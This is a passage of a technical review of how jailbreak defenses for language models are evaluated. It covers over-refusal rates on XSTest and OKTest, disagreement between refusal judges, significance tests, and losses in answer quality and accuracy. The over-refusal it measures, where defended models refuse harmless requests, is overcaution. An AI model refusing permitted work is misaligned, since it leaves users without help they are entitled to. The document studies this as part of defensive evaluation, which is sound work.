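No single rule for partial refusals suits every purpose. One user may get a short lecture followed by ten good suggestions, which is a minor annoyance, while another may get a long refusal followed by one vague sentence of help. Counting both replies as refusals makes the defense look worse than it is, and counting both as answers hides the damage. The evaluator should report full and partial refusals separately.

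Replies that neither refuse nor answer are hard to classify. Röttger and colleagues count any attempt to answer as compliance, even if it is wrong or irrelevant, but count a reply that only suggests some other activity as a full refusal. Keyword matching would not flag an empty reply, like those SafeDecoding often produced on Gemma-2, or one that only repeats the user's question, because neither contains a listed phrase. A model judge that looks for a substantive answer could class the same replies as refusals. The evaluator might then conclude that the defense is too cautious when it has broken the model's text, which calls for a different fix. A fourth label for empty, garbled, repeated and off-topic replies keeps these failures out of the refusal rate.

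The label "XSTest refusal rate" doesn't identify the method a paper used, because Röttger, Kirk and Vidgen's XSTest code repository lets users label replies by hand or with an automated script. Keyword lists also need adjusting for each model, since models phrase refusals differently.

Keyword matching can work well on undefended models. Cui and colleagues found that it differed from GPT-4's judgments by only 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama-3-70B on samples of their requests. But a decoding-time defense usually changes the opening words of a reply, which is where keyword rules look for a refusal, so the two methods may not agree as well on a defended model.

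### Two judges of the same defenses

Wang and colleagues, for example, ran XSTest on Llama2-7b to test SSD, the method in which a small expert drafts tokens for the large model. They judged the replies both with a language model and by matching phrases. Their comparison includes SafeDecoding and Deep-Align. Deep-Align is the same Llama 2, further trained to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer, so it isn't a decoding-time defense. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

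| System | Refused, model judge | Refused, keywords | Difference in prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.0% (50) | 26.8% (67) | 17 |
| Deep-Align | 29.6% (74) | 49.2% (123) | 49 |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% (71) | 65.6% (164) | 93 |
| SSD | 20.8% (52) | 30.4% (76) | 24 |

SafeDecoding raised the number of refusals from the undefended model's 50 to 71 according to the model judge, and from 67 to 164 according to keyword matching. The refusal rate therefore rose by 8.4 or 38.8 percentage points, depending on the judge. The order of the defenses also changes, since Deep-Align refused slightly more than SafeDecoding according to the model judge but far less according to keyword matching. SSD added the fewest refusals of the three under both judges, 2 or 9.

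At least 93 of SafeDecoding's replies contained a listed phrase, but the model judge did not classify them as refusals. Many of these are probably partial refusals. Under SafeDecoding, a reply can open by declining and then go on to answer, as Xu and colleagues saw on harmful requests. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 70B gave many partial refusals even without a defense, and that GPT-4 as judge missed most of them. Some of the other replies may contain a caution or an apology that resembles a refusal, as in the hamster example.

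The judge's instructions could also matter, but how much is unknown. Wang and colleagues do not name the model that judged XSTest, list the phrases or report partial refusals separately. They call SafeDecoding prone to over-refusal, and both columns support this, but the amount is uncertain. An evaluator who has the replies could settle most of this by reading the ones on which the two judges disagree, about a hundred short texts for SafeDecoding. Reading a random sample of the rest would show whether both judges make the same mistakes.

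### How much of a difference is chance

XSTest is a small sample, so the measured rate would have been somewhat different if Röttger and colleagues had written a different 250 prompts of the same kind. The usual estimate of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. For a rate of 20% and 250 prompts, it is 2.5 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so it is 20% ± 5 points. SSD's rate of 20.8% is well within that interval. The interval for SafeDecoding's rate of 28.4% is about 23% to 34%, so the two intervals overlap slightly.

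Two rates can differ by more than chance even when their intervals overlap. Treating the two rates here as independent samples gives a difference of 8.4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 16. This calculation still leaves out useful information, because both systems answered the same prompts. Some XSTest prompts are hard for every version of Llama 2 and others are easy for all of them. This variation affects both rates equally and does not reflect the effect of the defense.

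A paired test removes it by using only the prompts where the outcome changed. The evaluator counts the prompts that only the defended model refused and those that only the undefended model refused. If the defense had no effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall in either group. McNemar's test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Wang and colleagues published only totals, so the splits in the table are invented to fit them.

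| Rise in refusals | Newly refused | Newly answered | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, model judge: 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| SSD, keywords: 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| SSD, keywords: 9 | 14 | 5 | 0.06 |
| SafeDecoding, model judge: 21 | 21 | 0 | about 0.000001 |
| SafeDecoding, model judge: 21 | 31 | 10 | 0.0015 |

SafeDecoding's rise is unlikely to be chance under either split. SSD's rise of two prompts is indistinguishable from chance however the outcomes changed. SSD may still increase refusals, since 250 prompts are too few to detect a rise of one or two points. The rise of nine measured by keywords could be real or due to chance, and readers need the split to decide. A paper can report the split in one line, with two counts for each defense.

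Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many prompts. At a refusal rate of 20%, 1,000 prompts give about ±2.5 points. The formula stops working at very low rates. If a defended model refuses none of 300 prompts, the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, but a true rate of up to about 1% is still consistent with the result.

These calculations cover only the choice of prompts, not errors by the judge. They also assume that the prompts are a fair sample of some larger group, which is questionable for hand-written sets. Röttger and colleagues found that very small changes to a prompt could sometimes turn a refusal into an answer. Randomness in the model's choice of words seems to matter less. Llama-2-7B refused 87.4% of OR-Bench-Hard-1K at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, and 85.5% at temperature 1, where it samples more freely.

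### A comparison of eight defenses on newer models

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared false refusals on three models newer than Llama 2: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They tested each model with no defense, with seven existing defenses and with their own, also called TERM. The harmless requests came from XSTest and the 300 test prompts of OKTest, which both contain benign requests with alarming wording. GPT-4o judged every reply, and any reply without a substantive answer counted as a refusal.

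Two of the seven existing defenses work directly on token probabilities. ROSE runs the model a second time with a prompt that encourages bad output, then suppresses the tokens that this prompt favours. Self-CD, which was designed to reduce over-refusal, compares the model's probabilities with and without an emphasis on safety in the prompt. The other five steer the model's hidden states, and TERM also acts on hidden states. If the model's attention over the preceding text stays more widely spread than it was during the prompt, TERM shrinks or reverses one layer's contribution to the most recent tokens.

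The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, first on XSTest and then on OKTest.

| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 / 4.0 | 4.0 / 6.0 | 16.8 / 10.7 |
| ROSE | 10.4 / 8.7 | 4.0 / 2.0 | 17.2 / 19.3 |
| Self-CD | 7.2 / 5.3 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 17.2 / 12.3 |
| Jailbreak Antidote | 12.8 / 4.3 | 8.0 / 5.7 | 22.0 / 11.3 |
| Surgical | 25.6 / 9.7 | 3.2 / 6.3 | 9.2 / 9.7 |
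| InferAligner | 24.4 / 14.7 | 7.2 / 6.0 | 34.8 / 16.3 |
| CAST | 6.0 / 4.0 | 4.8 / 4.0 | 16.8 / 19.3 |
| AdaSteer | 1.6 / 2.7 | 4.8 / 13.0 | 6.4 / 8.0 |
| TERM | 1.2 / 1.7 | 1.2 / 0.0 | 5.2 / 8.3 |

The two test sets can lead to opposite conclusions about the same defense. On Gemma-2, ROSE refused one more XSTest prompt than the undefended model but 26 more OKTest prompts. On Qwen2.5, AdaSteer added 2 refusals on XSTest and 21 on OKTest. With XSTest alone, both defenses would have seemed to cause almost no over-refusal. The model matters just as much, since Surgical more than tripled XSTest refusals on Llama 3.1 but nearly halved them on Gemma-2.

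TERM has the lowest average refusal rate on all three models, but Dang and colleagues developed it, so the size of its lead deserves scrutiny. On Llama 3.1, TERM refused 8 of the 550 prompts and AdaSteer refused 12. On Gemma-2, the counts were 38 and 40. These differences are too small to show that TERM is better. TERM's lead is clear only on Qwen2.5, where it refused 3 prompts and the next best defense, ROSE, refused 16.

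More surprisingly, TERM refused fewer harmless prompts than the undefended models did. On XSTest, refusals with Llama 3.1 fell from 18 to 3. This probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the chosen setting gave the lowest XSTest refusal rate in each of several searches over settings. When TERM altered the 8 most recent tokens, the model refused 1.2% of XSTest prompts, compared with 3.6% for 4 tokens, 5.2% for 16, and 10.0% for 32, which is more than the undefended model refused. The reported searches include no OKTest results, so OKTest is the fairer check. On OKTest, refusals with Llama 3.1 fell from 12 to 5.

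Dang and colleagues also counted paired changes, which few papers do, for TERM on five sizes of the newer Qwen3 model. On the 14-billion-parameter version, TERM answered 9 harmless prompts that the undefended model had refused and refused 33 that it had answered. By McNemar's test, a split this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.0003, so TERM did increase over-refusal there. The model's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2.4% to 8.8%, so the low rates on the three main models do not carry over to every other model.

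The comparison has two other limits. It leaves out SafeDecoding, so it doesn't show how expert mixing affects these newer models. The results for ROSE and Self-CD are also hard to interpret. On Llama 3.1, Self-CD refused exactly as many XSTest prompts as the undefended model. But on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares two answers to an ordinary instruction, Self-CD won only 2.27% of comparisons with the undefended model and ROSE won 2.81%. An equally good model would win half. Either these methods badly damaged the text or something went wrong when Dang and colleagues ran them. Whichever is true, a model can have an unchanged refusal rate and still give much worse answers.

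## Measuring the quality and accuracy of answers

To find damage that refusal counts miss, evaluators set tasks with checkable answers, ask a judge to grade open-ended answers, or calculate statistics from the text. These methods often disagree because a defense can harm an answer in several ways and no method detects all of them.

### How a defense harms an answer it does not refuse

Expert mixing can remove the best token from the candidate list. Suppose the main model is halfway through a sum and ranks "8" first, while a small expert ranks it fortieth. If the defense keeps only tokens that both models rank high, the list will usually fill with other tokens before the search reaches "8". The main model then has to write a different digit and base the rest of its calculation on it.

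How often the expert and the main model choose the same token depends on how alike they are. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) compared the chat version of Llama 2 with the version without chat training. In 77.7% of positions the chat model's token was also the other model's first choice, and in 92.2% it was among the top three. The models differed most near the start of an answer, and mainly on stylistic or cautionary words such as "However" and "sorry". An expert fine-tuned from the main model should therefore agree with it on most tokens after the opening, but a much smaller expert from another model family may not.

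Even if the right token stays on the list, a weaker expert can make a wrong token more probable. In an invented example, the main model gives the correct digit "8" a probability of 0.55 and the wrong digit "6" 0.25, while the expert gives "8" 0.15 and "6" 0.60. Under the mixing rule with a strength of 0.3, "8" scores 0.43 and "6" scores 0.36. At 0.8, "8" scores 0.23 and "6" scores 0.53. SSD uses these two strengths for the Llama 2 models, so it can cause an arithmetic error if it misclassifies a hard sum as a jailbreak and switches to the higher one.

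Defenses that score each candidate token have a different weakness, which is that they rate unfinished sentences. Take the warning "Bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas, so never mix them." Up to "toxic gas", it could be the start of dangerous instructions, and a low score there may push the model into a different sentence that omits the warning. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) reports that current reward models, which rate text by how much people would like it, lead to sub-optimal continuations when they rate partial text. This is probably because developers train most of them on complete answers.

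The damage shows up as wrong results, shallower answers or repetition. Repetition can occur when the remaining candidates lead the model back to a phrase it has already used. The model may also begin with a refusal and then comply, which Xu and colleagues saw in 31 of 250 responses to harmful queries. If it did this on a harmless request, a quality benchmark would probably score the response as a slightly worse answer.

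### MT-Bench and Just-Eval

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench to test conversation and instruction-following. It has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and the humanities. Each question has two turns, the second building on the first. For example, one asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A strong language model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

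Lin and colleagues assembled Just-Eval, a set of 1,000 instructions from nine existing datasets, including MT-Bench. A judge rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Evaluations of jailbreak defenses usually leave out the safety score. Xu and colleagues used 800 of the instructions and the other five scores.

The SafeDecoding paper reports that its defense lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.63 on Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 on Llama 2, and calls these deviations of 1% and 5% negligible. The drop on Vicuna could be due to chance, because in-context defense raised Vicuna's score by more, to 6.81, and examples of refusals are unlikely to have made the model better at writing or mathematics.

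Just-Eval gives more detail about the same defense. The table shows how much SafeDecoding changed Vicuna's scores in three separate studies. The third study is *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025).

| Score (1 to 5) | Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| Clarity | +0.06 | +0.09 | −0.05 |
| Factuality | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.02 |
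| Depth | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Engagement | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.27 |
| Average | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

Helpfulness fell by 4% to 7% and depth by 5% to 6% in all three studies, but small gains on other scores kept the drop in the average to about 1%. The defended model evidently gave less help and less detail, though its answers were as clear and as free of visible errors as before. Evaluators should therefore report the five scores separately.

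Absolute scores are not comparable between studies. Undefended Vicuna averaged 4.34, 4.13 and 3.28 in these three studies, which may have used different versions of the model. Zheng and colleagues also warn that absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge changes. Only the difference between the defended and undefended models' scores, when the same judge grades both, can be compared between studies.

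### Separating refusals from worse answers

A fall in a benchmark score can come from a few refusals or from slightly worse answers throughout. Suppose that a refused question scores 1, the lowest mark on MT-Bench, and that the defense leaves all other answers unchanged. If the undefended model averages q and the defended model s, the share of refused questions r must satisfy

s = (1 − r) × q + r × 1, so r = (q − s) / (q − 1).

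For SafeDecoding on Llama 2, this gives (6.38 − 6.07) / 5.38, or about 6%. The score would also fall by the same amount if the defense refused nothing and answers lost 0.31 points on average. The table gives the result for each system that Xu and colleagues tested.

| System | MT-Bench, Llama 2 | Equivalent refusals | MT-Bench, Vicuna | Equivalent refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 6.38 | 0% | 6.70 | 0% |
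| SafeDecoding | 6.07 | 6% | 6.63 | 1% |
| Paraphrase | 5.52 | 16% | 5.76 | 16% |
| In-context defense | 3.96 | 45% | 6.81 | none |
| Self-examination | 1.31 | 94% | 6.48 | 4% |
| Expert model alone | not tested | | 3.46 | 57% |

For self-examination, the percentage is close to a real refusal rate. This defense either leaves an answer alone or replaces it with a stock sentence, so on Llama 2 it must have blocked the answers to roughly 94% of ordinary questions. For paraphrase, the percentage is probably misleading, because the defense rewords the question and doesn't refuse anything itself. The rewording may drop a detail, such as the instruction about the letter A, and then the model answers a different question.

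The expert model's Just-Eval scores also show that refusals barely affect some measures. On Vicuna, the expert scored only 2.61 for helpfulness, against 4.25 for the undefended model, because it tended to refuse harmless prompts. Its clarity score was still 4.23, since a refusal is usually easy to understand.

Evaluators should therefore score answered and refused questions separately. They label each reply using the methods for detecting refusals, report the share of refusals, and compare quality only on the questions that both models answered. If they instead average each model's scores over the questions it answered, a defense can seem to improve the model. Suppose that an undefended model scores 9 on five easy questions and 5 on five hard ones, for an average of 7. The defended model refuses two of the hard questions and answers the rest exactly as before. It averages 6.2 if each refusal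 scores 1, and 7.5 if refusals are left out. The undefended model also averages 7.5 on the eight questions that both answered, so the defense did not change the quality of the answers.

Some defenses control only the first tokens of an answer. If such a defense leaves those tokens unchanged, greedy decoding should produce the same answer as the undefended model. The evaluator can therefore count the answers that changed and have the judge compare only those, so that identical answers don't dilute the result.

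### Accuracy on GSM8K

Each GSM8K problem has one correct number as its answer, so a program can check the result without relying on a judge's taste. Wang and colleagues used GSM8K to compare SSD with SafeDecoding and with Deep-Align, their safety-retrained version of each model. The table gives the scores in percent.

| Model | Undefended | SafeDecoding | SSD | Deep-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
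| Llama2-7b | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | 11.6 |
| Llama2-13b | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | not tested |
| Vicuna | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 81.8 | not tested | 75.2 | 10.3 |

On the two Llama 2 models, SafeDecoding lost less than SSD. This is expected, because SafeDecoding normally stops intervening after two tokens and its expert is as large as the main model, while SSD lets a 1.1-billion-parameter expert influence the whole answer. SSD lost more on the 13-billion-parameter model than on the 7-billion-parameter one, probably because the larger model was further ahead of the expert in ability.

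The order is reversed on Vicuna, where SafeDecoding lowered the model's score by 9.1 points, more than a third. If Wang and colleagues kept the usual setting, which applies the defense only to the first two tokens, the main model did all the arithmetic alone, so the harm must have come from the altered opening. It may have led Vicuna to state a result before working it out, or to decline some problems. Wang and colleagues do not report which, but an evaluator could find out by reading the defended model's replies to the problems that only the undefended model solved.

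This loss is hard to see in the judge's ratings. In the same study, SafeDecoding raised Vicuna's factuality score on Just-Eval from 4.29 to 4.42. A reader who saw only that figure would conclude the defense had made the model slightly more accurate.

Wang and colleagues write that SSD leaves utility largely intact, which is reasonable for Vicuna and Llama2-7b but generous for Llama3.1-8b, the most recent model they tested. Its share of wrong answers rose by about a third, from 18.2% to 24.8%. Its helpfulness score also fell by 7%, from 4.23 to 3.93, whereas none of the five Just-Eval scores fell by as much as 4% on the three older models.

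Another problem with the GSM8K scores is that Wang and colleagues calculated them with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "She has 5 apples left" and the model writes "She has 6 apples left", four of the five words match, so the wrong answer would score 80%. Zheng and colleagues consider such overlap measures ineffective for open-ended questions. They work even worse for arithmetic, where one word can determine whether the answer is correct.

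Wang and colleagues do not say whether they compared complete solutions or only final numbers. Their scores suggest they compared only final numbers, because two worked solutions to the same problem would normally share far more than 16% of their words. The undefended scores for Llama2-7b and Vicuna are also in the same range as the 20.0% and 16.5% that Gu and colleagues measured on 200 of the problems. Even if only final numbers were compared, a defended model could lose marks for writing "18 dollars" instead of "18". It is safer to extract the final number from each answer and require an exact match.

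### Losses from other inference-time defenses

Gao and colleagues compared eight defenses on Vicuna-7B, including their own, Activation Boundary Defense (ABD). ABD acts on the model's hidden states at a few layers rather than directly on token probabilities. It pulls unusually large or small values back towards the average and leaves ordinary values almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues report that ABD affects general ability by less than 2%, while other defenses reduce it by up to 37%.

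Both figures refer to the average Just-Eval score, with GPT-4o-mini as judge.

| Defense | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 3.28 | |
| ABD | 3.33 | +1.6% |
| Self-examination | 3.29 | +0.3% |
| Paraphrase | 3.27 | −0.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 3.25 | −1.0% |
| Intention analysis | 2.69 | −18.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 2.25 | −31.4% |
| Self-reminder | 2.24 | −31.7% |
| Retokenization | 2.06 | −37.3% |

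The 37% loss came from retokenization, which splits the words of the prompt into smaller pieces to break up attack strings, so it doesn't measure the effect of decoding-time defenses. SafeDecoding, the only decoding-time defense in the comparison, lost 1%. ABD produced a small gain.

The perplexity filter shows why it matters to separate refusals from quality. It passes a request on unchanged or blocks it, so it cannot make an answer shallower. The helpfulness score with the filter still fell from 3.48 to 2.16. If a blocked request scores 1, the filter must have blocked about half of the harmless instructions. The self-reminder presumably failed differently, because Gao and colleagues observed that it made Vicuna give overly simple answers. Gu and colleagues measured a loss of only 2% from a reminder on Llama 2, so the 32% loss here may be specific to this model or to the wording of the reminder.

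ABD also needs an accuracy test before its result can support a claim about general ability. Just-Eval includes some mathematics and coding, but a judge rates the answers, and the published average combines those ratings with those for other tasks. SafeDecoding lowered Vicuna's score on the same kind of average by only 1%, but Wang and colleagues found that it lowered Vicuna's GSM8K score by more than a third.

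### Measures of fluency

A fluency measure is meant to detect text that reads badly, whether or not its content is right. Perplexity is the most common. A second language model reads the answer and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n).

If the second model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives the formula for a closely related measure, coherence, which is the average log-probability of the answer given the prompt under an outside model, OPT-2.7B. Coherence is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so higher values are better.

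Predictable text isn't necessarily good. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a low temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable tokens, produced low perplexity but limited diversity. Perplexity also depends on which model calculates it. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for this, may assign low probability to correct code or technical prose. Using the undefended model creates a different bias, since it will tend to assign higher probability to its own choices than to any that a defense has altered.

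Repetition measures count recurring phrases. The usual formula multiplies the shares of two-word, three-word and four-word sequences that are distinct. The text "stay safe online stay safe online" has 3 distinct pairs out of 5, 3 distinct triples out of 4, and no repeated sequence of four, so its diversity is 0.6 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.45. A low score can come from a model stuck in a loop, but also from a legal clause or a program that has to repeat a phrase, and long answers repeat more than short ones. The stock refusal "Sorry, I cannot answer your question" repeats nothing and scores 1. A defense that refuses more can therefore improve its repetition score, so the evaluator has to remove refusals before calculating it.

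Readers can judge fluency directly, but human evaluation is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a strong model to pick the better of two answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *GUARD* (2025) also reports strong agreement between people and models on coherence and fluency, though it tests a general decoding method, not a safety defense.

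Model judges have known biases, though the published rates come from 2023 models and current judges may do better:

- Position: GPT-4 reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases when Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers. A defense that changes little produces many such pairs, so the judge should see each pair in both orders and count a win only if it prefers the same answer twice.
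- Length: Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a reworded copy of a list the answer already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7%.
- Mathematics: GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it had a reference solution, this fell to 3 of 20.

Tone can mislead a judge as well. Deep-Align raised Vicuna's engagement score from 3.93 to 4.36 while its GSM8K score fell from 24.6% to 11.0%. Wang and colleagues traced the higher engagement score mainly to the retraining data, which had taught the model to open with phrases such as "Of course! I'm happy to help." Length explained little of the increase, since the retrained model still scored 4.31 when they held its answers to an average of 180 words, close to the undefended model's 179. A decoding-time defense that changes the opening words could likewise raise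 or lower this score without affecting the content.

### Fluency under reward-guided decoding

Reward-guided decoding, as the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls the use of a reward model's scores during generation, puts fluency at particular risk when it intervenes at every token. One such method, ARGS, takes the most probable candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

probability + w × safety score,

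where w is the strength setting. Suppose that a natural next word has a probability of 0.70 and a safety score of 0.40, and an awkward one has 0.02 and 0.90. At w = 0.5 the natural word wins by 0.90 to 0.47. At w = 1.5 the awkward word wins by 1.37 to 1.30, although the model considered it 35 times less likely.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) tested how decoding-time defenses affect answers that needed no intervention. It compared ARGS and two related methods, controlled decoding and CARDS, with ordinary decoding on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. All the methods used the same classifier, which estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe and so at least partly addresses the problem of judging half a sentence. Each setting covered 500 prompts, and an 8-billion-parameter model judged helpfulness.

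On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harm, all three methods made answers that were already safe less helpful and less similar to the undefended model's. Einbinder and colleagues attribute this to frequent intervention. Their own method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged unless a candidate's estimated chance of a safe ending falls below a threshold c, in which case it draws another candidate. It showed no significant loss on the answers that were already safe. Over all answers, its balance of safety and helpfulness was in most cases only comparable to that of the other methods, but its answers were clearly more similar to the undefended model's.

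Einbinder and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the filter disturbs a safe answer. If every prompt has a 95% chance of a safe answer, the limit is c/(1 − c) × 0.05/0.95. At c = 0.5 the filter would disturb at most 5.3% of safe answers, and at c = 0.8 at most 21%. The limit holds only for exact probabilities, which the classifier can only estimate. They therefore set the threshold using a separate set of safe answers, and the measured rate then stayed close to the target.

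Similarity to the undefended model's answer measures quality only indirectly, because a better answer would differ from it too. Two answers sampled from the undefended model also differ from each other, so an evaluator should first measure how similar they are and use that as the reference. *Collab* (2025), which guides decoding with several models, measures the text more directly and reports better diversity and coherence than its baselines. It defines coherence as the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer, so its scores can't be compared with the log-probability that is also called coherence.

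The most detailed measurements of how fluency changes with strength come from a related technique, guidance in masked diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a text in any order instead of from left to right. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) reports that GPT-2 perplexity was lowest at a guidance strength of 0.5 on all seven tasks. On the sentiment task, it fell from 84 without guidance to 31. Perplexity rose above a strength of about 1, and at 4 it was 3.6 to 11.2 times the minimum. Reward-guided decoding may not follow the same curve, but testing a defense at only one mild setting could be misleading, because the defended text could have a lower perplexity than the undefended text there and a stronger setting could still ruin it.

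## Checking whether the benchmark can detect the damage

A benchmark score can stay the same after a defense is added because the defense does no damage, or because none of the questions would reveal the damage. Many utility benchmarks consist of school mathematics, science or programming questions, which a model has almost no reason to refuse. A defense can therefore make the model much more cautious about sensitive-sounding requests without changing its scores on these benchmarks.

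### Why ordinary questions miss refusals

SafeDecoding's mixing rule shows why. In the earlier example about killing a computer process, the defended model refused once α exceeded 1.5, because the expert was much less likely than the main model to open with "Sure".

Suppose that on a school mathematics problem the main model scores "Sure" 0.95 higher than "Sorry", and the expert scores it 0.85 higher. At α = 3 the defended model still scores "Sure" higher, by 0.95 + 3 × (0.85 − 0.95) = 0.65, and it would keep answering until α passed 9.5. A benchmark of such problems would record no refusals at any strength an operator is likely to choose.

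An evaluator can test a benchmark's sensitivity by deliberately damaging the undefended model, for example by replacing its answer with a stock refusal whenever the request contains a word such as "kill", "steal" or "drug". Users would notice this fault quickly. If the benchmark score barely changes, an unchanged score for the real defense is weak evidence that the defense doesn't cause extra refusals. MT-Bench can detect more obvious damage, since SafeDecoding's expert model, run alone, scored about half as high on it as undefended Vicuna. But that expert also refused many ordinary questions, and a defense that refuses only the sensitive-sounding ones would be much harder to detect.

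### The same defenses on two kinds of question

In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues measured refusals for the same defenses on ordinary questions and on XSTest. They used masked diffusion models, which can fill in words in any order. The ordinary questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and MBPP (basic Python programming). They drew 180 prompts at random from each of these sets and from XSTest, and used the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals. On the ordinary questions they counted only refusals, not correct answers, so the results don't measure accuracy.

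The self-reminder and RPO act on the prompt. RPO appends a fixed string of characters that its developers optimised to resist attacks. DiffuGuard, a decoding-time defense, changes how the model masks and refills words, and it repairs suspicious passages. ReFuse, Hazimeh and colleagues' own method, reads the model's hidden states before the answer has any words and either returns a stock refusal or lets the model proceed normally.

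The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused. "Ordinary" is the average over ARC-C, MATH-500 and MBPP.

| Defense | LLaDA-8B, ordinary | LLaDA-8B, XSTest | Dream-7B, ordinary | Dream-7B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 12.22 | 1.11 | 28.33 |
| Self-reminder | 0.93 | 20.56 | 2.62 | 27.49 |
| RPO | 0.19 | 28.33 | 5.59 | 57.97 |
| DiffuGuard | 0.00 | 13.33 | 3.34 | 48.98 |
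| ReFuse | 0.74 | 15.56 | 1.48 | 33.33 |

On LLaDA, the ordinary questions barely showed the increase in refusals that XSTest detected. The self-reminder made the model refuse 5 of the 540 ordinary questions, and RPO made it refuse one. On XSTest, the self-reminder raised refusals from 22 of 180 prompts to 37, and RPO raised them to 51. Each defense gave the same XSTest refusal rate on LLaDA-1.5 as on LLaDA, while the undefended LLaDA-1.5 refused 10.00%. This adds little independent support, because LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA.

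Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain these rises. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared WildGuard with three human annotators on replies to the XSTest prompts. Where all three annotators agreed, WildGuard matched them on 96.3% of replies and phrase matching on 90.0%. An error rate of 3.7% would affect about 7 of 180 replies, while the rises on LLaDA were 15 and 29. Some errors would also affect the defended and undefended models equally.

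The pattern is less clear on Dream, where the self-reminder left XSTest refusals almost unchanged. RPO made the model refuse 11.70% of the programming tasks, though it refused none of them without a defense. Ordinary benchmarks can therefore reveal over-refusal when it extends to the tasks they test.

DiffuGuard's effect also depended on the model. On LLaDA it added only two XSTest refusals, but it protected weakly, lowering the average attack success rate from 63.29% to 46.09%. On Dream it raised XSTest refusals from 28.33% to 48.98%. The 48.98% is uncertain because Hazimeh and colleagues left out invalid replies and replies that WildGuard could not classify. The largest sample of the 180 replies that could give this rate is 147, with 72 refusals, so they must have left out at least 33. If the sample was 147, counting the 33 omitted replies as answers would make the rate 40%, and counting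 them as refusals would make it 58%. Both are well above the undefended rate, but unusable replies are also damage if the defense caused them.

XSTest can miss damage too. Hazimeh and colleagues tried a faster version of ReFuse that needs one fewer pass through the model before generation. On LLaDA, the faster version refused 11.11% of the school science questions, and the standard version refused 2.22%. Both refused 15.56% of XSTest, so an evaluator needs both kinds of question.

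The sizes of these effects do not carry over to decoding-time defenses on ordinary language models. A reminder stays in the model's context for the whole answer, whereas SafeDecoding changes two tokens, and a diffusion model does not have to choose an opening word before it writes the rest. Tests of decoding-time defenses can still miss refusals in the same way, because detecting them depends on how close the questions are to something the model would refuse. Gu and colleagues' results for D-STT on Gemma-2 show the same pattern, with XSTest refusals rising while the mathematics score stayed the same.

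### Defenses as binary classifiers

In *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, Panda, Nizar and Wick (2024) criticised evaluations that looked mainly at the attack success rate and so missed over-refusal. They compared defenses the way statisticians compare binary classifiers, counting refusal of a harmful request as a correct detection and refusal of a harmless one as a false alarm. A test that sends only harmful prompts cannot distinguish a defense that refuses correctly from one that refuses everything, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*.

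In experiments with Llama 2 models, Panda and colleagues found over-refusal as high as 100% among existing defenses. Their own defense, which prompts the model or a second model to improve the response, reduced the success rate of the GCG attack from 46% to 0% with little increase in over-refusal or loss of general instruction-following.

Their worst case comes from Llama 2, which refuses many harmless requests even without a defense, so it is a poor guide to how current models would behave. Their lasting contribution is the method of scoring both kinds of request together, which Long and colleagues later applied to the probability of refusal.

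### Other ways to miss the damage

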